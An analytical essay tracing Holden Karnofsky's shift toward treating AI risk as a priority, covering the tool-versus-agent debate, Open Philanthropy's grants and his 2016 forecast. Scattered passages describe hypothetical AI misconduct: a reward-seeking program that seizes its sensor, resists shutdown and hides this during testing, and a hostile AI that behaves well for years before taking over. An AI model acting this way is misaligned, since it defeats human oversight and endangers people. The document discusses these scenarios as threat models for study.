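In June 2014, GiveWell's Alexander Berger wrote in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that most academic AI researchers seemed unconcerned about powerful autonomous agents. He was inclined to defer to them, although he had seen no rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern. In a dissenting note added to the post, Karnofsky asked whether researchers had good reason to think action unnecessary or were simply not acting, and he guessed the latter. When he quoted this note in 2016, he left out an earlier sentence in which he said that the stakes justified work on AI even if the probability of having an impact was relatively low. That argument is closer to the reasoning he had attacked in 2010 than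 his later account suggests, although a relatively low probability need not be tiny.

Karnofsky was already leaning this way when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in July 2014. Bostrom argued that AI could go quickly from human level to far beyond it, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent with the wrong goal. In one of his examples, an AI that has to settle a mathematical conjecture converts the solar system, including the people who wanted the answer, into computing hardware. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release. He thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though presented more clearly and carefully, and he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

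Instead the book received much positive attention, and Russell agreed publicly that there was a value alignment problem. Karnofsky's friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of its points were new to their colleagues, who could hardly have rejected them years before. None of the AI researchers he read used anything like the tool-agent distinction to argue against the book. Open Philanthropy staff called the published criticisms largely unconvincing in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up of the shallow investigation. They agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the wrong scenario, such as a conscious machine with negative emotions, when Bostrom worried about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

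In early 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. GiveWell had paused its investigation until the conference, and Steinhardt and a colleague, Howie Lempel, attended on its behalf. Many prominent researchers then signed an open letter that recommended research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Elon Musk committed $10 million to such research. In March Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Karnofsky did not think the letter clearly endorsed Bostrom's arguments, because its wording was too broad. But from everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, he concluded that he had been wrong to think that experts had unstated counterarguments.

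### What the evidence was worth

Karnofsky did not put numbers on any of this, but a toy calculation with invented ones shows the logic. Suppose he starts out 80% confident that the experts have strong counterarguments. If they do, there is a 20% chance that none appears during a year of public debate. If they do not, there is a 90% chance that none appears (a weak argument might still look strong). The year passes and none appears. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

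(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.16 / 0.34 ≈ 0.47

His confidence falls from 80% to about 47%. A second debate with the same result would lower it to about 16%, but only if it were independent of the first. The book's reception and the conference were not independent of each other, since Bostrom and Russell took part in both.

The result depends heavily on the 20%. If the experts were too busy or too embarrassed to speak up, their counterarguments could easily have stayed hidden. If the figure is 80% instead, Karnofsky's confidence falls only to 78%. That was roughly the situation in 2012, when few researchers had any reason to answer MIRI in public. A widely read book and a conference on the subject then gave them a reason, so the absence of a good answer was stronger evidence that none existed.

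Open Philanthropy's treatment of the open letter is more questionable. Its staff were unsure whether the signers wanted research on losing control of advanced AI. They saw a reason to take the problem more seriously if the signers did, and also a reason for concern if the signers did not, because they would then take the signatures as a sign that the signers had not engaged with the question. An observation cannot support a conclusion if every possible result would have supported it. The argument holds up only because the researchers could instead have explained in public why the worry was misplaced.

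People who have never thought about an argument have neither refuted nor confirmed it, so the experts' lack of a good answer did not show that MIRI was right. It still brought Karnofsky closer to MIRI's view. He had found the basic logic plausible since 2007 and had held back largely because of what he assumed the experts knew. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions and had no bearing on any recognized near-term problem. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about them more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

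That conclusion weakens some of his own evidence. If AI researchers are not experts on the risk, their failure to produce a good objection gives us less reason to think that none exists. Karnofsky had good grounds for rejecting the idea that experts already knew why MIRI was wrong, but he had much less evidence against there being a good objection that nobody had yet worked out.

### The lesser causes

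Karnofsky called his change of mind about the experts the most important factor. The only technical factor was that he had learned more about deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favor those that earn a reward. A program that learns by acting is already an agent, so he thought an agent might be much easier and faster to build than a tool. Both methods also make it very hard to see why a program does what it does. That is a serious problem for a tool, because its user has to understand a plan before approving it.

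Yudkowsky had raised the problem of opacity in 2012, in the comments under *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had proposed a tool version of AIXI, the reward-seeking agent. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, and people would adjust the program until the policy looked safe. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could represent the world in any terms, so nobody would know what its calculations were about. He added that most AI algorithms are hard for humans to understand, citing neural networks and the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms. Karnofsky suspected that the people behind the Netflix entry had good interfaces for understanding it. He later wrote that he had always recognized that transparency might be hard to achieve, but had felt this was unlikely until he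 saw the excitement around deep learning.

He had also come to trust effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. He had known some of its early members since 2007 and had thought they drew extraordinary conclusions from thin arguments. But by 2016 Open Philanthropy's own research had led it to causes they already favored, such as farm animal welfare and preparing for pandemics. He was also impressed by how carefully some of them reasoned, especially Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI's better management also influenced him somewhat.

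Over the same years, Karnofsky became less insistent on feedback loops, which he had once thought necessary for doing good. In a GiveWell review of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy and in his own reading, he found more people than he expected who had made a lot of progress by reasoning alone. His main example was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used simple logic to reach views that repelled many people at the time, including support for equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts. This is fairly weak evidence. Karnofsky admitted that he had kept no good records of his reading, and people who reasoned their way to nonsense are less likely to be remembered than Bentham. He had considered this bias and did not think it explained everything. In a later interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that AI safety researchers can now often tell whether they have solved a problem.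 The field therefore does much better by his old standard than it did in 2012.

Karnofsky said that these causes had partly driven one another. Once he saw AI risk as something effective altruists had noticed early, his opinion of them improved, which made him more willing to believe their arguments about AI risk. Treating both changes as evidence for the risk therefore counts some of the same evidence twice. The agreement on animals and pandemics is better evidence of effective altruists' judgment, because it did not depend on AI.

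### What was left of the tool argument

Karnofsky only partly gave up his view on tools. In 2016 he wrote that the approach still had some potential, though he saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible. In the write-up of the shallow investigation, Open Philanthropy also considered it plausible that advanced tools would come before agents, and cited his 2012 post for the idea that this could substantially change the situation for people preparing for the risks. The main belief he gave up was that the distinction between tools and agents explained the experts' lack of interest. He also became less sure that the distinction was important at all.

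He had reason to doubt that explanation much earlier. In his 2012 essay, Yudkowsky listed people who had thought about advanced AI without settling on tools as the obvious solution, including the AI pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk and did not mention the idea. Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. For example, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. One commenter replied that the well-known AI researchers Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins considered tool AI the most likely approach, but gave no source.

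Yudkowsky's list was good evidence against Karnofsky's guess about what the experts had in mind, but weaker evidence against the inference behind the guess, because the experts could have had some other objection. Russell did draw a similar distinction in his 2014 interview with GiveWell. He said that an AI that only judged whether propositions were valid would carry less risk than one that made decisions, and that most of the remaining danger would come from how people used its answers. But he did not treat this as a reason to stop worrying about agents.

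### Whether he should have changed his mind sooner

Karnofsky expected readers to wonder whether he had changed his mind simply because his social circle had changed. He thought this was a factor, "though a relatively minor one". By 2016 he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy. His other housemates were not closely tied to effective altruism, and he saw little of its members outside work.

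His friends may have mattered more as sources of information. Much of what he knew about AI researchers' opinions came from friends and advisors, some of whom were already interested in AI risk and may not have heard a typical range of views. But the published interviews and the public response to *Superintelligence* did not depend on his friends, and they supported the same conclusion. His friends probably affected when he changed his mind more than whether he did.

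He also asked how far he had been "mistaken", by which he meant that he should have changed his mind faster and easily could have, or that he had held his old views for bad reasons, such as wanting to avoid low-status people or failing to understand the argument. He knew of no good way to assess this, but he did not feel he had been mistaken in this sense. He had discussed the arguments at length with their defenders and considered his own motives at the time, and he had needed new observations to change his mind. He accepted that other people had understood the subject better and had rationally disagreed with him, and he thought his new views might be as flawed as the old ones.

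Karnofsky is convincing about his motives but a little easy on himself about how slowly he changed his mind. His inference rested on a claim about what AI researchers thought, and he could have asked them. Before the 2012 post he tried out the tool idea on friends in technical fields, but he does not describe trying to find out why AI researchers ignored MIRI. GiveWell's interviews in 2014 took only a few months. In his defense, he had been thinking about MIRI mostly in his own time. He resolved to spend more time on strange but potentially important ideas, and to require less proof that experts had ignored an idea rather than rejected it.

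### Tools and agents since then

For several years the most capable AI systems looked more like tools than agents. In April 2023 a contributor to the online discussion *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but was still extremely non-agentic. The contributor still thought agents would probably come, and they soon did. By 2026 the leading models work as agents. They write and run code, operate other software, and often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

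In a typical setup, an ordinary program gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and requests the next action. This is very close to the "master program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. Karnofsky was right that general question-answering systems could come first. But he expected people to feel little temptation to connect such a system to the world, and they felt a strong one, because having a person approve and carry out every step is slow and expensive. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on long tasks, so the surrounding program is not the only thing that makes them agents.

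Some researchers still want to build something closer to a tool. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of it would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. It would have no goals of its own in the world. It could help with research and also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if the chance was too high.

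Karnofsky had thought tools would be the natural way to build AI, whereas Bengio and his colleagues expect companies to keep building agents unless somebody deliberately builds something else. Bengio and his colleagues still have to show that a very capable predictor would not learn to choose its answers for their effect on the reader, which was Yudkowsky's worry in 2012. A guardrail restrains only the agents whose developers install it, so it would not stop the careless seventh team in Muehlhauser's reply.

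## The 2016 decision to make AI risk a funding priority, and what followed

In May 2016, four years after his criticism of the institute, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a major priority. He explained the decision in two blog posts. The first, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), defined the kind of AI he had in mind and estimated how soon it might arrive. In the second, he argued that a philanthropist could do something useful about the risk.

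### Transformative AI and the 20-year forecast

Karnofsky wrote about "transformative AI" instead of AGI and gave two definitions. Roughly, it is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. The detailed definition covers AI that fits at least one of three descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists would have to do, unaided, to develop another technology that people come to regard as the main driver of such a transition.
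- It can perform the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

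The new term removed two of his old objections. In 2011 he had expected narrow AI to make the institute's work moot before any AGI existed, but narrow AI that changed the world that much would now count as transformative. In 2012 he had complained that the institute's scenario depended on several claims all being true. The detailed definition requires only one of three descriptions to be met, so each added description makes the forecast more likely to come true. He could therefore take the new scenario seriously while keeping most of his doubts about the institute's.

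Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He was moderately confident in this estimate, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more. He wrote that without this forecast, AI would probably still have been a focus area for Open Philanthropy, but a lower priority.

The most useful survey Karnofsky knew of was by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom (2014), who asked AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. He did not rely on the survey much, because he suspected that the researchers had answered off the cuff and that people who took part in such surveys were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

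He gave more weight to deep learning because it bore on whether AI would need a separate insight for every mental skill or a few general methods would cover most of them. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On one speech-recognition test, errors had fallen from about 24% to about 8% in four years. DeepMind's AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. Another program had learned to play many Atari games about as well as people do, without special tuning for each game. Karnofsky thought that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough for transformative AI.

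Karnofsky relied most on long discussions with his technical advisors Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other early-career researchers, they were listing the "core open problems" of AI, the kinds of reasoning that humans can do and that researchers had not yet reproduced. The list did not seem especially long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. Together, their views pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

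Karnofsky admitted that his advisors were close friends and fairly junior, and that he could not expect to convince readers who had not heard the discussions. This was the weakest part of the published case. His estimate depended heavily on a few friends and an unpublished list, though he had once criticized the institute for lacking impressive endorsements. Open Philanthropy later tried to justify such beliefs more thoroughly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalled that it began building a team around 2019 to investigate and document them, including how soon transformative AI might arrive.

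### Pascal's Mugging again

Karnofsky recalled that he had once dismissed arguments about AI risk as a form of Pascal's Mugging. He still held that "I can't prove the probability is very low" is no reason to call it fairly high, but he thought this case was different because his 10% estimate depended on what his investigation found. He would have lowered it if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisors had given lower odds.

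He also thought he could tell probabilities of this size apart. He gave a chance of 5% or less to two other developments that might have looked about as likely before he investigated them. One was meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. The other was a drug that would work against a broad range of cancers as effectively as Gleevec does against a few.

The 10% estimate answers only part of Karnofsky's 2010 objection that he had no number for the institute's chance of success. It is the chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years. He gave no figure for the chance that such AI then causes a catastrophe, or for the chance that a donor's money prevents one. If these were, say, 5% and 1%, the chance that the money averts a catastrophe in those 20 years would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. That is far higher than the one in a billion he had discussed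 in 2010, and it could justify a lot of spending. But the 5% and 1% are invented, and he used to distrust guesses of this kind.

Karnofsky was now more willing to act on guesses. Open Philanthropy practiced what it called hits-based giving, which means funding projects that will probably fail, since the few successes may be very large. Ten grants of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of doing $50 million worth of good, are worth five times their cost on average, although there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. A funder whose grants have all failed can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgment, so the feedback loops Karnofsky had demanded in 2012 are weak in this kind of giving.

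### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the second post, Karnofsky applied the three criteria Open Philanthropy used to choose causes. The first was importance. He expected AI to do far more good than harm overall, but saw two ways transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe. Misuse risks come from people, such as a dictator or a terrorist group with a powerful new technology. Misuse had been his main worry about the oracle he discussed with Tallinn in 2011. Accident risks come from AI systems that pursue a goal their makers specified badly, or that fail to detect when their circumstances have changed.

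His example of an accident involved reinforcement learning. A program that plays Atari games gets its reward by raising its score. A much more capable program with access to the real world could instead take control of the sensor that reports the reward, set it to the maximum and prevent anyone from switching the program off. This would correctly solve the problem as the programmers wrote it. The program might pass every test before doing this, because the tests gave it no opportunity. Muehlhauser had made nearly the same point about AIXI in 2012.

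Karnofsky still thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely, partly because he expected people to take precautions. He was less inclined to work on a third kind of risk, that automation would put people out of work and increase inequality, because it would probably develop gradually and others were already paying attention to it.

Karnofsky found the work neglected, because only a few organizations focused on reducing the risks and few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. Elon Musk, the only comparable private funder he knew of, had shifted his focus to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit AI company.

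Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to argue that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would be obsolete. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, his advisors and other researchers had shown him problems that seemed worth solving however long transformative AI took, such as teaching a program what people value or making it recognize unfamiliar situations. Second, if there was a real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, early work might matter mainly if it arrived that soon.

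The second reason can matter a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and work done in 2016 has a 30% chance of being relevant in that case but only a 2% chance if it arrives later, the early case adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% to the chance that the work is useful and the late case adds 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%. The early case is unlikely, but it accounts for more than 60% of the total. So far Karnofsky's new view has held up better than his old one. The leading systems of 2026 are still deep neural networks, and developers still struggle to stop them from exploiting badly designed rewards.

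Before publishing, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers they did not know well to talk with them, and made a particular effort to find skeptics. They spoke with 25, about three quarters of whom were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. They met fewer strong skeptics than expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. The conversations made them only slightly more confident. That seems right, because most of the researchers had not thought much about the question, and a few prominent people who were probably very skeptical had declined to talk.

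Karnofsky listed several reservations. His forecast might be wrong, catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy to prevent, and AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves. Planning for something so distant might be futile, and publicity might lead to alarmist reporting and premature regulation. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", because his closest advisors and the effective altruism community reinforced his views. The 25 conversations were a partial check on this, but the forecast still came mainly from his friends. In 2016 he committed mostly senior staff time, and he promised a formal review after about a year.

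### The grants to MIRI

Later that year, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI, for only $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisors (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Paul Christiano) and eight outside academics reviewed the four that MIRI had written up. An Open Philanthropy program officer also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

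The reviewers generally found the work difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors also strongly agreed that the institute's mathematical work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, the possibility that had led Karnofsky to make AI risk such a high priority.

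The advisors were not neutral. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach in the October 2013 conversation, while Christiano, who had attended its first workshop, was the most optimistic. But the outside academics were not impressed either. MIRI had predicted that reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more time for discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, the reviews could hardly have counted in MIRI's favor.

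Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI money, partly because it was unsure of its own assessment and expected MIRI to bring more researchers into the field. It also wanted to recognize MIRI's early work explaining the value alignment problem, which MIRI had described in depth by 2001. It had reservations too, and thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. MIRI may therefore have contributed to these researchers' silence about the problem, which Karnofsky had once taken as evidence against MIRI.

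The later grants were much larger. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, about half of MIRI's budget. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the main reason was that an outstanding machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed a single result, on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Open Philanthropy was still skeptical because of most of its technical advisors' opinions, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. That is enough under hits-based giving, which does not require most experts to agree. This standard is easy to meet, since a funder who consults enough experts will probably find one who is enthusiastic.

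Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* recorded a further grant of $2,652,500. A committee set the amount, and Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons much as before. Open Philanthropy noted that the same was true of a two-year grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI (2020) called this its largest grant to date and expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. The four grants total $14.6 million, though Open Philanthropy never said that the mathematics had convinced it.

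MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a $10 million donation from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who started Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. By then MIRI had turned mainly to policy and public outreach, so the donation is not evidence about the mathematics either.

### OpenAI and the personal ties

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced its largest early grant in this area, $30 million over three years to the AI developer OpenAI. This was 60 times its first grant to MIRI. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only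 on safety.

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were also its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most suitable partners largely on the basis of its technical advisors' views. At least two of those advisors therefore worked for OpenAI, a conflict of interest that remained despite the disclosure.

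The judgment about OpenAI's importance was right, but there is much less evidence that the partnership made OpenAI safer. Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 partly because they thought it was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety research. They and other former employees then founded Anthropic. If the report is accurate, two of the people closest to Karnofsky thought OpenAI was moving in the wrong direction while he was helping to oversee it.

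Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*). By then he was married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In *We’re Not Ready* (2023) he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. On 29 April 2024 he left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He wrote in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024) that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking and wanted to end any confusion about that, especially given his marriage. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on safety planning.

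### His views in 2025 and 2026

In January 2014 Karnofsky thought AGI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. By July 2025 he was much more worried. He told Rob Wiblin, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that humanity's handling of AI deserved a score close to 0 out of 10. If people stayed this reckless, he thought the odds of things going well were roughly 50-50. He also described how a hostile AI might take over by behaving well for years, while people came to trust it and put it in charge of more and more.

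Critics argue that by competing at the frontier, Anthropic encourages the race it warns about. Karnofsky replied that this would be a good objection if every company secretly wanted to slow down, but that many do not believe in the risks or do not care. He said Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it stopped. He also argued that a company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that others copy, try out rules that governments might later impose, and tell the world what its models can do. He conceded that progress would slow a little if everyone who shared his worries left the AI companies. He would like slower progress, but he thought their departure would do more harm than good.

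His argument depends on how other developers would behave, which he misjudged in 2011, when he trusted them not to connect a powerful tool to the world. He now expects many of them to race regardless of the danger, which fits their conduct since then much better. Even if he is right about them, Anthropic's safety work may not outweigh what the company adds to the race, and nobody has measured either effect.

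The sharpest dispute has been about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required, and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic replaced it with a third version on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and that Karnofsky had advocated the change. He added that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

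Karnofsky defended the new version in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had expected some people to be upset. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if its competitors made no similar ones. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one critic answered that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Another said that people had chosen careers because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what. He wrote that he had always hoped such policies would lead to regulation, and had never counted on companies to pause voluntarily.

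His writing from before he joined Anthropic supports him on the last point, because in it he suggested "escape clauses" for companies whose rivals ignored the rules. But the critics mainly objected to what Anthropic's employees had told them, and his own caution is not relevant to that objection.

Another commenter was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money. Karnofsky's wife stood to become extremely rich when Anthropic went public, which it did on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before, more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement criticizing the risks the company was taking. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter, led the statement.

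Karnofsky's financial interest in Anthropic cannot explain why he changed his mind about AI risk, because he had done so by 2015, about five years before the company existed. But it is a good reason to be careful with his views on whether a safety-minded company should stay in the AI race. 80,000 Hours noted that, because of his wife's position, nobody could see him as independent wherever he worked. That is true, but an employee who defends the company's policies is less free to disagree with it than an outside researcher.

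### The forecast after ten years

Half of the 20 years have passed, and AI does not yet clearly meet Karnofsky's detailed definition. It has come closest on scientific research. AI systems now solve famous open problems in mathematics, and Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that they had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But no AI has yet done, unaided, all the scientific work behind a technology that has transformed the world. People may recognize such a technology only long after AI has developed it.

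AI is further from meeting the test about jobs. Much of the world's work is physical, including most farming, building and caring for the sick, and AI cannot do most of it unaided. Employers still hire people for most of the work people did in 2016, and productivity has not jumped as it would in a new industrial revolution, but this is limited evidence because Karnofsky's test is about what AI can do, not how widely employers use it. AI could meet the alternative test, half of the world's wages, sooner, since office work pays better than most physical work. Surveillance and autonomous weapons have not brought about a comparable transition either.

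Amodei predicted in June 2026 that if AI kept improving with more computing power for another year or two, the result would probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would very likely satisfy the first part of Karnofsky's definition years before the forecast's deadline. Amodei runs Anthropic and was one of the three advisors behind the original forecast, so his prediction is not an independent check on it. The progress since 2016 is better evidence, and it makes 10% look too low, although Karnofsky did say "at least" 10%. A skeptic's forecast of 1% in 2016 would look much worse.
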